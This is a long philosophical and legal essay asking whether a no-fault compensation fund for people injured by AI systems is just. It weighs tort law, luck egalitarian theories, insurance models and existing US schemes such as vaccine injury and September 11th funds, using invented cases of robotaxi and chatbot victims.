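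The case for charging AI companies applies equally to other businesses that profit from putting people at risk. A taxi company with human drivers also earns fares by exposing pedestrians to a one-sided risk, and airlines do the same to people on the ground. If Omar should be compensated without having to prove carelessness, so should someone hit by a careful taxi driver.

AI is also an awkward category for this purpose, because the technology is used in many different activities. If every AI company paid the same levy, a translation service's customers would help pay for robotaxi accidents, although they gain nothing from robotaxis. Charging each company for its own risks would avoid this. Keating allows the relevant enterprise to be as small as one company or as large as a whole society, as in New Zealand's accident scheme, and says drawing the boundary takes political and legal judgement.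 But a boundary around all AI and nothing else would group robotaxis with translation services and separate them from ordinary taxis.

Arthur Ripstein objects that there is no coherent position between tort and universal social insurance. He thinks that if it is arbitrary to make compensation depend on chance, it is also arbitrary to compensate only misfortunes caused by carelessness. Keating replies that people have reason to resent unfair treatment by others but not natural bad luck. This distinguishes Omar from Carol, because the robotaxi company treats Omar unfairly if it keeps its profits and leaves him with his loss, whereas nobody has treated Carol unfairly.

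But Omar's legitimate complaint is that he has to bear the cost of other people's rides. He no longer bears it once he is fully compensated at the company's expense, even if the money comes through a scheme that also pays Carol. Fletcher's suggestion that victims of one-sided risks should have priority would matter if the scheme could not afford to pay everyone. Even then, Omar would share that priority with people hit by ordinary taxis, and Fletcher does not explain why he should come before Carol if her need were greater.

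## The luck egalitarian case against tort and against special schemes

Neither Omar nor Carol chose the risk that blinded them, and to a luck egalitarian this matters more than whether a robotaxi or a disease caused the blindness. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished option luck, which is how a person's deliberate gambles turn out, from brute luck, which is how risks turn out when the person did not deliberately take them. An investor whose shares collapse has bad option luck, while someone who catches meningitis has bad brute luck. Luck egalitarians want society to make up for bad brute luck, at least in important areas of life, but many would leave people with the results of their gambles.

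Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann define brute luck slightly more broadly, as any misfortune that a person could not reasonably have avoided. A soldier injured in service has bad brute luck even though she chose to enlist, because enlisting is a reasonable choice, but a healthy man who is poor because he prefers the beach to a job does not. They object that accident law makes equally careless people pay very different sums and awards equally injured people very different sums.

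### What careless people pay

Waldron's *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss* (1995) describes two equally careless drivers, Fate and Fortune, who both glance at the same shoe sale. Only Fate hits a motorcyclist and faces a ruinous $5 million claim, while Fortune owes nothing.

Lapses like theirs are very common. Keating cites a 1970 US government study of "good" drivers in Washington, D.C., meaning those with no accident in the previous five years. On average, they made at least nine errors in five minutes of driving.

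Herstein, in *Legal Luck*, uses "legal luck" for cases in which a person's legal rights or liabilities depend on facts outside their control. Fate couldn't control whether anyone was in front of him, or who. He might have owed a few hundred dollars if he had hit an empty van, or far more than $5 million if he had hit a highly paid surgeon with brittle bones.

One defence of the law is that it enters every careless driver in the same lottery. If glancing at a shop window carries a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $5 million injury, Fate and Fortune each faced the same chance of a $5 million bill, which matches the risk they imposed on others. Waldron sees something grimly fitting in this, but thinks it arbitrary to expose drivers to such a lottery if victims could be compensated in a better way. He prefers a fund to which injured people apply directly. He expects drivers to prefer it too,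 since the lottery exposes them to a real chance of ruin and the best outcome is paying nothing.

The legal philosopher Tony Honoré argued that the lottery is fair over a whole lifetime. A driver who pays damages for one careless moment has had many others that harmed no one, so the good and bad luck should roughly balance. But Arthur Ripstein points out that someone who causes a terrible accident in his first week of driving has had very little good luck to offset it, and may never drive again.

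Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann add a complaint from a driver who is never careless. David normally drives well, but one morning he speeds because he is late and hits Amy. Ed speeds and runs stop signs every day. That same morning, he would have hit another car if a bird had not made its driver swerve. Fran takes the same route as Ed and always drives carefully, taking extra care because of him. David owes Amy a large sum, while Ed and Fran owe nothing. Even if David and Ed had equal chances in the lottery, Fran can object that the law treats her no better than Ed, whose driving makes her journey harder.

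Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann would charge careless people something even when they hurt nobody, and perhaps charge them less than full damages when the harm is far out of proportion to the carelessness. The legal scholar Christopher Schroeder proposed one such scheme, in which all careless people pay for the harm they could be expected to cause. With the invented odds above, Fate and Fortune would each pay $500, and 10,000 such drivers would together pay the $5 million that one motorcyclist needs. The difficulty is catching the 9,999 drivers who hurt nobody. Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann accept that respect for privacy limits how far a state should try, and they would be content with something like the fines that police already impose.

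An AI fund could repeat Fran's problem. If every firm pays the same levy, a firm that tests its system thoroughly pays as much as one that tests it badly. A levy based on past accidents would be fairer among large firms, whose accident records show how safe they are, but a small careless firm could avoid accidents for years by luck.

### What injured people receive

Amy, Bill and Carol are equally blind, but only Amy can expect full compensation. Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann apply what they call the fairness test, which asks whether luck plays an unjustified part in what people pay for similar wrongs or receive for similar losses. Their argument about victims has four steps:

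1. A society of equals should protect everyone's bodily integrity against brute luck, because people need it to pursue almost any plan of life.
2. Amy, Bill and Carol have lost the same part of it, and none of them is responsible for the loss.
3. Their payments differ because of whether a careless person caused the loss and how much insurance that person had, and the victims controlled neither.
4. They should therefore receive compensation on equal terms, whatever the source of the loss.

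This conclusion rules out a fund open only to AI victims as clearly as it rules out the present tort system. It does not require any particular institution, and Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann would accept social insurance or something closer to tort, as long as the terms were equal.

Most tort theorists would answer that Amy's claim belongs to corrective justice and Carol's to distributive justice. Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann reply that this only describes how the law sorts the two cases, and that people who value equality still need a reason to sort them that way. They also doubt that the law separates harm by people from harm by nature. When General Motors decided to close its operations in Flint, Michigan, thousands of workers lost their jobs but had no claim in tort. Before Hurricane Katrina, money for strengthening the levees had gone elsewhere, and people who lost property partly as a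 result had no tort claim either. These examples are weaker than they look, because a tort theorist can say that the law distinguishes wrongs from everything else, and that closing a factory usually violates nobody's rights.

They have a better point about money. Damages depend heavily on lost earnings, so lawyers have less reason to take cases from children, old people and the low-paid, but customers all pay the same price for the product that might injure them. Suppose a surgeon and a cleaner take the same number of robotaxi rides, each with a one in a million chance of blinding the passenger, and the surgeon would receive $3 million in damages and the cleaner $600,000. The expected cost is $3 for each of the surgeon's rides and 60 cents for each of the cleaner's. A uniform fare would include the average, $1.80, so the cleaner would pay $1.20 a ride towards the surgeon's protection. An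 AI fund that replaced lost earnings out of a flat levy would create the same subsidy.

The argument has limits that its authors admit. They assume, without trying to prove, that justice should reduce the role of luck, so the argument gives anyone who rejects that premise no reason to accept its conclusion. They also restrict their claim to a core of important losses, which includes bodily injury but not disappointment in love or at cards. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson rejects luck egalitarianism, but they think she could reach the same conclusion, because people need their bodily integrity to live as equal citizens.

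### Three blind people and one fund

An invented example helps show the effect of an AI fund. Nora goes blind when she is hit by a self-driving car whose maker is careless but solvent. Pavel goes blind because a medical AI system recommends the wrong dose, and the careless firm behind it is bankrupt. Carol goes blind from meningitis and has no one to sue. Each suffers $1.5 million in financial losses. Health insurance and disability benefits cover $300,000 of that regardless of the cause, which leaves $1.2 million. Nora recovers all of the remainder in court, and Pavel recovers 10% of it, or $120,000.

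| Losses still uncovered (invented figures) | Tort alone | AI fund | The AI fund's money shared by all three | Full cover for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora, solvent firm | $0 | $0 | $400,000 | $0 |
| Pavel, bankrupt firm | $1,080,000 | $0 | $400,000 | $0 |
| Carol, meningitis | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
| Total paid out | $1,320,000 | $2,400,000 | $2,400,000 | $3,600,000 |

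The fund does what luck egalitarians want for Nora and Pavel. Neither chose which firm's system would injure them, and with the fund, how Pavel lives no longer depends on whether a stranger goes bankrupt. On this point it is clearly better than tort. But it does nothing for Carol, who had no more control over the cause of her blindness than they had over their injuries. Before the fund existed, she and Pavel were in almost the same position. Now he has $1.2 million more than she does to put towards identical losses.

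Sharing the same $2.4 million among all three would leave each of them $400,000 short. Nora would object, because she would lose money that she could have recovered in court. A legislature could avoid this by letting her sue and splitting only the extra $1,080,000 that the AI fund costs between Pavel and Carol. If Pavel got $480,000 and Carol got $600,000, each would still be $600,000 short. This is less equal than splitting everything, but it takes nothing from Nora and treats Pavel and Carol, who get nothing from tort, the same.

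Vincent would go further and include people who have never lost anything. Someone born blind may need the same equipment and help with work as Carol, but has not suffered an accident or a reduction in welfare. If what matters is how badly off a person is, even a scheme for all accidents is too narrow, because it selects people by how their troubles began. Vincent would therefore pay benefits only for serious deprivation, and only for the serious part of it. A highly paid surgeon who went blind would get enough to live decently, but not necessarily her old salary. That fits the concern with brute luck well, since high earning power depends partly on luck in talent and upbringing. But Nora would get much less than a successful tort claim would give her.

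### Wrongs, misfortunes and outcomes

Amy's supporters can say that she has suffered both blindness and a wrong, while Carol has suffered only blindness. Some rights theorists treat the wrong as prior to questions of distribution. According to *Rights, Social Justice and Responsibility in the Law of Tort* (2012), a distribution can be justified only if it protects certain moral rights and remedies wrongs. If so, a government may not take away Amy's claim against David just to put her in the same position as Carol.

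Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann are not sure that an injury caused by another person is worse than one caused by nature. Someone who loses a relative to a drunk driver may regain some sense of control by campaigning against drunk driving, but someone who loses a relative to lightning has nobody to campaign against. Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann do accept that a wrong may also injure the victim's dignity, and would allow an additional payment when it does. For instance, Amy and Carol might each receive $1.2 million for their blindness, and Amy another $50,000 for the way David treated her.

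This way of dividing the question seems right. The wrong done to Amy explains why she should get something that Carol does not, but it doesn't explain why Carol should go without rehabilitation or an income. Remedying the wrong doesn't require that either, because a public scheme could pay both women and then recover Amy's share from David or his insurer. The reply gives even less support to a no-fault AI fund, which would pay Omar, whom nobody wronged, as generously as Nora.

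Goldberg and Zipursky (2007), in *Tort Law and Moral Luck*, defend treating Fate and Fortune differently. They argue that people can be responsible for a wrong without having controlled everything that made it one. In their view, tort law exists so that people who have been wronged can seek redress, and only Fate has injured someone who could seek it. They therefore see luck in whether carelessness causes harm as a natural part of tort law rather than an arbitrary one. They also defend holding people to an objective standard that some cannot meet, as English courts do with learner drivers.

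This explains well why the motorcyclist may sue Fate and nobody may sue Fortune. An outcome can belong to a person even though chance helped to produce it, and most people in Fate's position would feel responsible for the injury. But Fate's responsibility bears on what he owes, and much less on what the motorcyclist needs or whether someone with the same injury from another cause should get less help.

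Enoch, in *Luck Between Morality, Law, and Justice*, takes the opposite side, arguing that if there is no moral luck, there should be no legal luck either. Enoch also argues that legal luck is not importantly different from plain luck that has legal implications, because for the state there is no important difference between doing and allowing. So if the state may not let chance decide what Fate owes, it also seems to need a reason for letting chance decide what Carol receives.

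### Liability insurance and whose luck it removes

In real life Fate would probably have insurance, and Baker (2008), in *Liability Insurance, Moral Luck, and Auto Accidents*, criticises Waldron for leaving it out. Waldron left it out deliberately because he thought that if tort is fair only when insurance corrects it, there might be a better way to achieve the same result. Baker answers that car liability has never functioned without insurance anywhere, so Waldron is comparing a no-fault fund with an imaginary system.

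Insurance would remove luck completely for careless drivers only if it covered everything they could owe and premiums depended on how carelessly they drove, not on whether they had crashed. American car insurance meets neither condition fully. When Baker was writing, a typical state required only $25,000 of cover for each injured person, although many middle-class drivers bought $100,000. But accident lawyers told him that individual defendants almost never paid anything themselves, because victims usually settled for the insurance money. The exceptions were drunk drivers, people with substantial assets who had bought too little cover, and some drivers who had caused deaths or very severe injuries.

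So insurance largely answers the complaint about Fate and Fortune, since careless drivers who hit nobody help to pay for those who do. It answers Fran's complaint less well, because premiums depend on things like where a driver lives and only loosely on how carefully she drives. Careful drivers therefore help to pay for carelessness too, and Fran may pay nearly as much as Ed.

Insurance does far less for victims. If Bill has lost $1.5 million and the driver who hit him has $25,000 of cover, the policy pays less than 2 per cent of his loss, and his health insurer may claim part of that. Carol gets nothing from it. Baker concludes that philosophers should worry less about luck among drivers and more about luck among their victims.

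That advice applies even more strongly to AI. A bankrupt AI company's owners usually lose only what they invested, so the law already protects them from the ruin that Fate faces. The company's victims have no such protection. If a government wants an AI fund because liability is a lottery, its best reason is that people like Pavel can be harmed by a firm and still fail to recover damages, whereas Carol never had a liability claim.

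### The egalitarian case for negligence

According to an argument published in 2001, egalitarians who would compensate people only for losses they are not responsible for must accept a system based on negligence, because they cannot accept either strict liability or social insurance for all accidents. Strict liability would make careful people pay for accidents they could not reasonably have prevented. Social insurance would compensate people who hurt themselves through their own recklessness, at everyone else's expense.

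The argument does not support negligence law as courts often apply it. Under the usual cost-benefit test, people must take more care around the rich because the rich have more to lose. A delivery driver might have to slow down outside a law firm but not outside a school for cleaners. The test therefore moves resources from poorer people to richer ones. The 2001 argument covers other tests and concludes in favor of a principle of proportional responsibility that treats commercial and non-commercial cases differently.

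This objection is a real difficulty for schemes that pay everyone in full regardless of what they did. Suppose a drunk man runs into the road to impress his friends, and a robotaxi breaks his legs, although nobody could have designed it to stop sooner. He loses $500,000. A luck egalitarian may well object to making careful taxpayers bear all of that loss. But Nora, Pavel and Carol took no such gamble, so the objection gives no reason to refuse them compensation. A general scheme could also reduce awards according to responsibility. If an assessor judged the man 80 per cent responsible, he would receive $100,000, while Carol would still receive full compensation.

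Egalitarians of this kind cannot stop at negligence law either. It pays nothing to Omar, who was hit by a carefully designed car, or to Carol. Both are as innocent as Nora, so a principle that compensates people for losses they are not responsible for should include them. The argument is strongest as it is framed, as a claim about accidents alone. It depends on who behaved unreasonably in an accident, and it gives no reason to think that society owes less to people who are ill.

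A no-fault AI fund faces the same objection as social insurance, because it would pay the drunk man and charge careful firms for his injuries. To reduce his award, the fund would have to investigate his conduct, which would make claims slower and more expensive. Vincent answers the objection differently, by denying that causing one's own hardship determines what one should receive. Responsibility could still affect benefits, but only for some further reason, such as deterring people from taking the same risk. On that view, even the drunk man might get a wheelchair and enough to live on.

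### A first step or a new privilege

It would be odd to refuse Pavel $1,080,000 because a government has not yet helped Carol. Refusing it would make the two of them more equal, but Carol would be just as blind and poor. Most egalitarians care about people's welfare as well as equality, so they can count Pavel's gain as good. It is harder to say whether his gain also advances equality.

One simple measure is the sum of the gaps between each pair of people in the table. Under tort, Nora is $1,080,000 ahead of Pavel and $1.2 million ahead of Carol, and Pavel is $120,000 ahead of Carol, for a total of $2.4 million. Under the AI fund, Nora and Pavel are level and each is $1.2 million ahead of Carol, so the total is also $2.4 million. It stays the same because the fund closes the gap between Nora and Pavel but widens the gap between Pavel and Carol by the same amount.

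Whether the AI fund reduces inequality on this measure depends on how many people are in each position. If ten people are in Carol's position, the total rises from $14.28 million under tort to $24 million under the fund, because the fund closes Pavel's gap with one person but widens his gap with ten. If ten people are in Nora's position and only one is in Carol's, the total falls. Disease and old age blind far more people than AI does, so an AI fund for blindness would increase inequality on this measure even though it made no blind person worse off. Other measures might give more weight to gaps between people with the same kind of legal claim, but that would assume that the cause of a person's loss should decide whose treatment we compare with theirs, which luck egalitarians deny.

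Partial schemes can also affect what a government does next. Vincent reports the legal scholar Jane Stapleton's explanation of why reformers have so often limited their schemes to accidents. They noticed an urgent need to replace tort but overlooked people who had no compensation system at all and whose need was therefore greater. Because they saw themselves as replacing tort, they also tried to match its generous awards. In Stapleton's view, this extended unjustified preferential treatment to a larger group.

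Generous awards make a scheme harder to extend to more people. Suppose that each year in one country, ten people go blind because of AI and 1,000 go blind at a similar age for other reasons. Paying each AI victim $1.2 million would cost $12 million a year, which a levy could easily raise. Extending the same terms to the others would cost another $1.2 billion. Paying all 1,010 people $400,000 each would cost $404 million. Baker describes the same choice in moving from fault to no-fault cover for road accidents, where paying more people requires either more money or smaller payments to existing claimants. AI victims who already had $1.2 million awards would have good reason to resist a reduction.

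A special fund may also have a political drawback. Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann cautiously suggest that tort and welfare have remained separate for so long because the elite that benefits most from tort also controls what welfare pays. They offer no evidence for this, and AI victims are hardly an elite. But a fund could satisfy both the people whose injuries attract the most attention and the firms that want protection from lawsuits, leaving Carol with fewer allies. It could equally well win her allies by giving the government a working claims office and showing voters that injured people can be paid without a trial.

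A legislature can design the fund to make the better outcome more likely. It could set awards at a level it could afford for everyone with the same loss, and set a date in the law for admitting people injured in other ways. Pavel would receive less than he would from a fund built to match tort, and Nora might keep her right to sue for the rest. Luck egalitarians could reasonably support that as a start. A fund that replaced forty years of Pavel's earnings and made no provision for Carol would still help him greatly, but they would have to defend it as help for Pavel and not as a step towards equality.

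## Choice, consent and the insurance that equals would buy

Carol did nothing to bring on her meningitis, while the drunk man who ran in front of a robotaxi chose to risk his legs. Many people harmed by AI fall between them, because they chose to use the system that hurt them. Luck egalitarians have to decide how far such a choice weakens a claim to compensation. *Luck egalitarianism* (Brouwer and Kloeg, 2025) quotes Dworkin's test for option luck, which is whether the luck comes from a risk that a person "should have anticipated and might have declined".

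### Four people and what they chose

Omar, the pedestrian whom a careful company's robotaxi blinded, is the easiest case. Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann ask whether the victim could reasonably have avoided the risk. Omar could not, so his injury was not option luck. He did choose to go out, but staying at home has its risks too. As Fennell (2009) points out in *Odds and Ends*, almost any misfortune counts as option luck if it is enough that the victim could have done something else.

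Insurance complicates even this case. Anderson (1999) explains in *What Is the Point of Equality?* that, for Dworkin, brute luck becomes option luck once everyone can insure against it on equal and affordable terms. If any adult could buy cover against robotaxi accidents for $30 a year and Omar had not done so, his uninsured loss would be partly his own doing.

Suppose Ruth sees flashes of light in one eye and asks a chatbot whether she needs a doctor. It replies that she is probably tired. She waits a week and loses the sight in that eye to a detached retina. She chose to ask the chatbot and to wait, and a line on the screen warned her that it makes mistakes. But the warning didn't include how often it is wrong about eyes, and she couldn't easily tell its wrong answers from its right ones. She thought she was getting information and didn't see that as taking a risk. If a doctor would have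 cost $300 that she didn't have, her alternatives were also poor.

The political philosopher Nicholas Barry argues that real choices rarely amount to option luck, because people seldom know all the risks, often have to take some gamble or other, and choose from very unequal positions. Knight (2015), in *Abandoning the Abandonment Objection*, replies that Dworkin never required full knowledge, and that a compulsory gamble is still a gamble if there are enough others to pick from. Knight's earlier article, *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism*, is stricter and limits option luck to gambles that people take willingly and in full knowledge of what might happen.

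On the strict definition, Ruth has suffered brute luck. On the looser one, that depends on the details. If the chatbot had mentioned that flashes can mean a detached retina, and there had been a free eye clinic on her street, her loss would be mostly option luck. Even then she might have a claim, since Eyal (2007) argues in *Egalitarian Justice and Innocent Choice* that disadvantages that result from perfectly free choices can still be unjust.

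Luck egalitarians hold only adults to their choices. If a boy of eight is harmed by eating a garden berry that a chatbot told him was safe, he has therefore suffered brute luck. His parents may have been careless to let him use the chatbot, but their choice is a matter of luck for him. However, Anderson reports Richard Arneson's view that it can be unfair to hold even adults fully responsible for choosing badly, because foresight, self-confidence and strength of will depend partly on genes and upbringing.

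The last case is a warehouse worker whose employer requires her to follow an AI system's instructions. The system sends her under a badly stacked shelf, which collapses on her. Eric Rakowski, the strictest of the luck egalitarians Anderson discusses, treats injuries in dangerous jobs as clear examples of option luck. But this worker's consent to the job is little evidence that she consented to the software, because she may have taken the job before the employer brought in the system, and she can refuse its instructions only by leaving. If every warehouse in the area uses similar software, Knight's condition about alternatives is not met either.

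Each of these people has a counterpart harmed by something other than an AI system. A patient may trust an out-of-date medical handbook, a child may believe an older cousin about the berry, and a worker may have to drive a faulty forklift. Ruth's choice and the handbook reader's are informed or uninformed for the same reasons. Yet a no-fault AI fund would pay Ruth even if she had knowingly taken the risk, and would refuse the handbook's reader even if he had no reason to doubt it.

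### Anderson's objection and the replies

Leo has chest pain, and a chatbot twice tells him to call an ambulance. Annoyed, he instructs it to play a doctor who thinks everyone worries too much. In that role it tells him to sleep it off, and he has a heart attack that leaves him unable to work. He anticipated the risk and could easily have declined it.

Anderson thinks luck egalitarians treat people like Leo monstrously. In one of her examples, an uninsured driver makes an illegal turn and causes a crash. On Rakowski's view, paramedics who learn that he was at fault and uninsured may leave him to die by the road. If he survives but loses his sight, a post office could justly turn away his guide dog while admitting the dog of someone born blind. Even a prudent mother who rightly drops her insurance to buy food when money is short would have no claim if she fell ill.

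Most luck egalitarians are unwilling to accept these results and support compulsory insurance. But Anderson says they can defend it only by telling citizens they are "too stupid to run their lives", which is also disrespectful. She would instead guarantee all law-abiding citizens the social conditions of freedom throughout their lives, whatever mistakes they make, because they are equals.

Her guide dog example is awkward for an AI fund. She was objecting to distinctions based on fault, whereas the fund would distinguish by cause, but it too would help some blind people and deny the same help to others.

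Knight answers in an earlier article that hardly any luck egalitarian would leave the driver to die, and that compulsory cover need not insult anyone. A humane society will treat uninsured people when they are hurt, and it is unfair to leave the bill to whoever was prudent or generous. So the state should tax everyone for a safety net, and may later bill careless people who can afford to pay. This is a good reason for compulsory cover, but Knight concedes that luck egalitarianism "gives way to urgent need" here, so the argument rests partly on something other than luck.

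Shlomi Segall, who applies luck egalitarianism to health, makes two changes to the theory. One defines brute luck by a similar test of reasonable avoidance. Nobody can reasonably expect Californians to move away because of a small earthquake risk, or firefighters to stay out of burning buildings, so they keep their claims to help, while a person who camps on an erupting volcano does not. This test protects the warehouse worker, and also Ruth if people in her position commonly and sensibly ask a chatbot first. Knight (2011), in *Inequality, Avoidability, and Healthcare*, objects that avoidability comes in degrees. Someone who buys a cheap house in an earthquake zone has accepted more risk than someone who paid more to live elsewhere, and the law might therefore give him somewhat less help.

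Leo is on the volcano, so Segall needs the other change. On Segall's version of luck egalitarianism, equality is never unjust, so helping Leo is allowed but not required. But a separate duty to meet basic needs does require it. Knight objects in a 2015 article that this duty would require spending any amount, however large, to bring a person from just below the threshold of basic need up to it.

Knight prefers to compensate people for bad option luck as well, and *An argument for all-luck egalitarianism* (Knight, 2021) defends this position at length. On this view, people should usually bear the expected loss from a gamble rather than its actual result. Suppose one in 20 people who sleep off chest pain like Leo's suffers a loss of 60, and the rest wake up well. The average loss is 3. Leo should receive 57, which leaves him with a loss of 3, and the other 19 could cover this by paying 3 each.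 But someone who slept off the same pain without consulting a chatbot took the same gamble, so he belongs in the same pool.

Fleurbaey (2007) explains why in *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*, using the example of a motorcyclist who takes off his helmet for a moment to feel the wind, and crashes. The rider controlled whether he wore the helmet, but not whether he crashed just then. Nor do his preferences justify leaving him to bear the outcome, since he wanted to ride without a helmet but did not want to be unlucky. Fleurbaey thinks people may have to answer for taking risks, but never for their luck.

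Dworkin defends option luck by arguing that sharing out the winnings would make gambling pointless, and so take away a life that winners and losers both wanted. This is convincing for roulette but has little force for Ruth or the warehouse worker, who got no thrill from the risk and would gladly have swapped it for a small certain loss. Fleurbaey does leave room for a moderate form of option luck. If the state sets everyone's compensation at what a cautious person would need, people who take bigger risks bear the extra loss themselves, though nobody has blamed them for being unlucky.

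### What equals would insure

To decide how much victims of brute luck should receive, Dworkin first imagines shipwreck survivors on an empty island who auction its resources among themselves, each bidding with the same number of clamshells. The division is equal when nobody would rather have someone else's bundle. But a blind survivor will still envy a sighted one, and an auction can't redistribute eyesight. So Dworkin asks what insurance people would have bought against blindness if they had equal means and an equal chance of going blind. *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being*, a set of 2017 course notes from Pomona College, explains that the state then collects the premiums as taxes and pays the benefits to people who are disabled.

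To apply the method to an AI fund, suppose that everyone has an income of 100 and faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 60 of it because of AI, and a 9 in 1,000 chance of losing 60 from some other cause. Nobody suffers both losses. Each person pays 0.06 towards insurance, so 1,000 people raise 60. That will buy either a narrow policy, which pays 60 to the one AI victim, or a broad policy, which pays 6 to each of the ten victims.

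To compare them, we need a measure of how much money matters to people at different incomes. A common choice is the natural logarithm of income, written ln. It treats equal percentage changes as equally important, so a rise from 40 to 44 is worth as much as a rise from 100 to 110. Expected utility is the average of these logarithms, weighted by each outcome's probability.

| Income after premiums and payments | No insurance | AI victims only | All victims |
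|---|---|---|---|
| Uninjured (990 in 1,000) | 100 | 99.94 | 99.94 |
| AI victim (1 in 1,000) | 40 | 99.94 | 45.94 |
| Other victim (9 in 1,000) | 40 | 39.94 | 45.94 |
| Expected utility | 4.5960 | 4.5963 | 4.5968 |

The last two figures come from these sums:

- AI victims only: 0.991 × ln 99.94 + 0.009 × ln 39.94 ≈ 4.5963
- All victims: 0.99 × ln 99.94 + 0.01 × ln 45.94 ≈ 4.5968

The gap looks tiny because almost no one is injured under either policy, but it is easier to see in dollars. If an income of 100 stands for $50,000 a year, the premium is $30. After the premium, the narrow policy is worth about $15 a year to the buyer and the broad one about $39.

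The broad policy is better because money does the most good where people have the least. The last dollar of the narrow policy goes to someone who already has nearly 100, while nine others are living on less than 40. A buyer should value the narrow policy exactly as much as one that covers every cause but pays only one victim in ten, chosen at random. Few people would want that policy, and paying only the victims hurt by machines is no better. The broad policy is better for anyone to whom an extra dollar matters less as they get richer, not just for people with logarithmic utility.

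If these buyers could choose their budget freely, they would go further and pay 0.6 each to cover all ten victims in full. That would leave everybody with 99.4 and raise expected utility to 4.5992.

Anderson worries that prudent people might not insure against very rare disabilities, which would leave the victims with nothing. Knight answers that the rarer a loss is, the less it costs to insure. This argument supports compensating victims of freak AI accidents, but it also supports compensating victims of every other kind of freak accident.

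### Changing the assumptions

All the losses in the example are equal. If the AI victim lost 80 instead of 60, prudent buyers would give that victim more. The best use of the same budget would be to pay 24 to the AI victim and 4 to each of the other nine, which brings all ten to the same income. But prudent buyers would also pay 24 to someone who lost 80 in a fire. The larger payment depends on the size of the loss, so a general scheme can make it without checking whether AI caused the harm.

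It also assumes that being wronged doesn't make a loss worse. Nora may well resent a company that skipped its safety tests, whereas Carol can't resent a bacterium. Buyers would want some extra cover for this resentment if money eased it, but would otherwise have no reason to insure against it. Even then, they would leave the other nine victims with nothing only if an extra dollar did at least two and a half times as much good for an AI victim as for another victim on the same income. Extra cover for resentment would also have to include Bill and exclude Omar, whom nobody wronged.

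The cost of handling claims could make more difference. Ten claims cost more to handle than one, and if handling each claim used up more than about 2.3 of the 6 available, the narrow policy would be better. But that is a reason to avoid small payments, and a policy that covered only the worst losses from any cause would avoid them too. AI claims may also cost more to check than others, because someone has to establish what the AI system did.

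The calculation leaves out any effect on safety. If charging AI firms made them more careful, that would be a reason to collect the money from them, whoever received it.

Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2023) raises two other objections, both to the method itself: nobody chose the hypothetical policy, and the average policy might not pay a disabled person enough to live on. Fleurbaey develops the second into a serious criticism. People insure against the situations in which they expect extra money to do the most good, which may not be those in which they would be worst off. Suppose blindness halved the utility a person got from any income. Buyers would then stop insuring once a blind person's income reached about 50, and would buy cover of only 10 instead of 60. The more an injury reduced the utility of income, the less compensation its victims would receive. Fleurbaey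 concludes that insurance markets deal well with stolen bicycles and burnt houses but badly with bodily accidents.

This is a good reason not to let hypothetical buyers set the amount of compensation for blindness, but it does not justify the narrow policy. Fleurbaey would judge a scheme by how people actually end up, giving priority to the worst off among people who differ only in their luck. The worst off have 39.94 under the narrow policy and 45.94 under the broad one.

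### Epstein's case for leaving it to insurers and charities

In Dworkin's scheme, the state buys insurance on behalf of imaginary buyers. Epstein (2008), a legal scholar and classical liberal, would rather leave the purchase to real people in *Decentralized Responses to Good Fortune and Bad Luck*. Epstein agrees that an extra dollar matters more to the poor and that inequality due to luck is not good in itself, but would use state programmes to correct it only as a last resort, arguing that they weaken the incentive to work and encourage interest groups to bend the rules in their own favour.

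Private insurance would provide much of the compensation. Epstein thinks pure brute luck is usually the easiest kind to insure. Health insurers worry that buyers already know they are ill, or will take less care once insured. Those worries hardly arise with a meteor, or with a robotaxi that hits a careful pedestrian, but they are greater with someone like Leo.

Charity would help people who had no insurance. Epstein believes that the fortunate have a real duty to share, which neighbours may urge them to meet but the state should not enforce. Donors can often tell bad luck from idleness better than officials can, and different groups favour different people, so each tends to help some whom the others miss. Charity is also kinder than Dworkin's theory, since rescuers do not ask whether a drowning sailor ignored the storm warning. Epstein adds that most misfortunes mix choice with chance, and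 that people born with more ability tend to choose better, so no court could reliably separate option luck from brute luck. Ruth's case suggests that he is right.

Epstein would also judge institutions by what people would choose before knowing their own place in society. Epstein says hardly anyone would prefer a world where everyone has 10 to one where 99 per cent have 100 and the rest have 1. That is surely true, but the same people would want insurance against ending up with 1. In a group of 100, if the 99 better-off people each gave up 1, the other person would have 100.

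Epstein would reply that they can buy the insurance themselves. But real buyers, unlike Dworkin's, do not have equal means. At twenty, Nora might have had to choose between a premium and her rent. Epstein also accepts that private cover can falter when a disaster hits many people at once, but points out that Hurricane Katrina overwhelmed the government too. AI could cause such losses, since one faulty update might give millions of people the same bad advice on the same day. Fennell argues more broadly that Epstein counts the costs of correcting luck through the state but says little about the costs of leaving it uncorrected, and does not fully show that private help avoids the faults of public help.

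These are strong objections to relying on insurers and charities alone. But Epstein's position also implies that a charity could support only people harmed by AI, since donors may help whomever they like for any reason. On his view, a compulsory levy reserved for the same people would be unacceptable, because it would use the state's power to favour one group of unlucky people over another.

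## Earlier special schemes and the reasons given for them

For more than a century, governments have run compulsory schemes of the kind Epstein opposes. The five below all operate in the United States. Each pays people hurt in one particular way and leaves out others with the same injuries.

| Scheme | What triggers payment | Who pays | What the injured person gives up | Typical payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
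| Workers' compensation | An injury arising from work | Employers, through insurance | The right to sue the employer for negligence | Medical care and usually about two-thirds of lost wages, up to a limit |
| Vaccine injury programme | An injury from a covered vaccine | Vaccine buyers, through a tax on each dose | Most claims against the manufacturer | About $420,000 on average |
| September 11th fund | Injury or death from the attacks or, since 2011, from the dust and toxins | Federal taxpayers | The right to sue anyone except those who took part in the attacks | About $236,000 on average since 2011 |
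| Price-Anderson Act | An accident at a covered nuclear site | Nuclear operators, through insurance and payments after an accident | Damages above a legal limit | Depends on the accident |
| Crime victim programmes | Injury or death in a violent crime | Mostly offenders, through fines | Usually nothing | About $2,500 on average in 2001 |

HRSA (2026), the federal agency that runs the vaccine programme, reports 13,310 successful petitions and 13,360 dismissals since 1988, with about $5.6 billion paid. The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists $16.88 billion in awards on 71,519 claims since 2011. Rabin (2003), in *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund*, reports that state programmes for crime victims spent just over $350 million in 2001.

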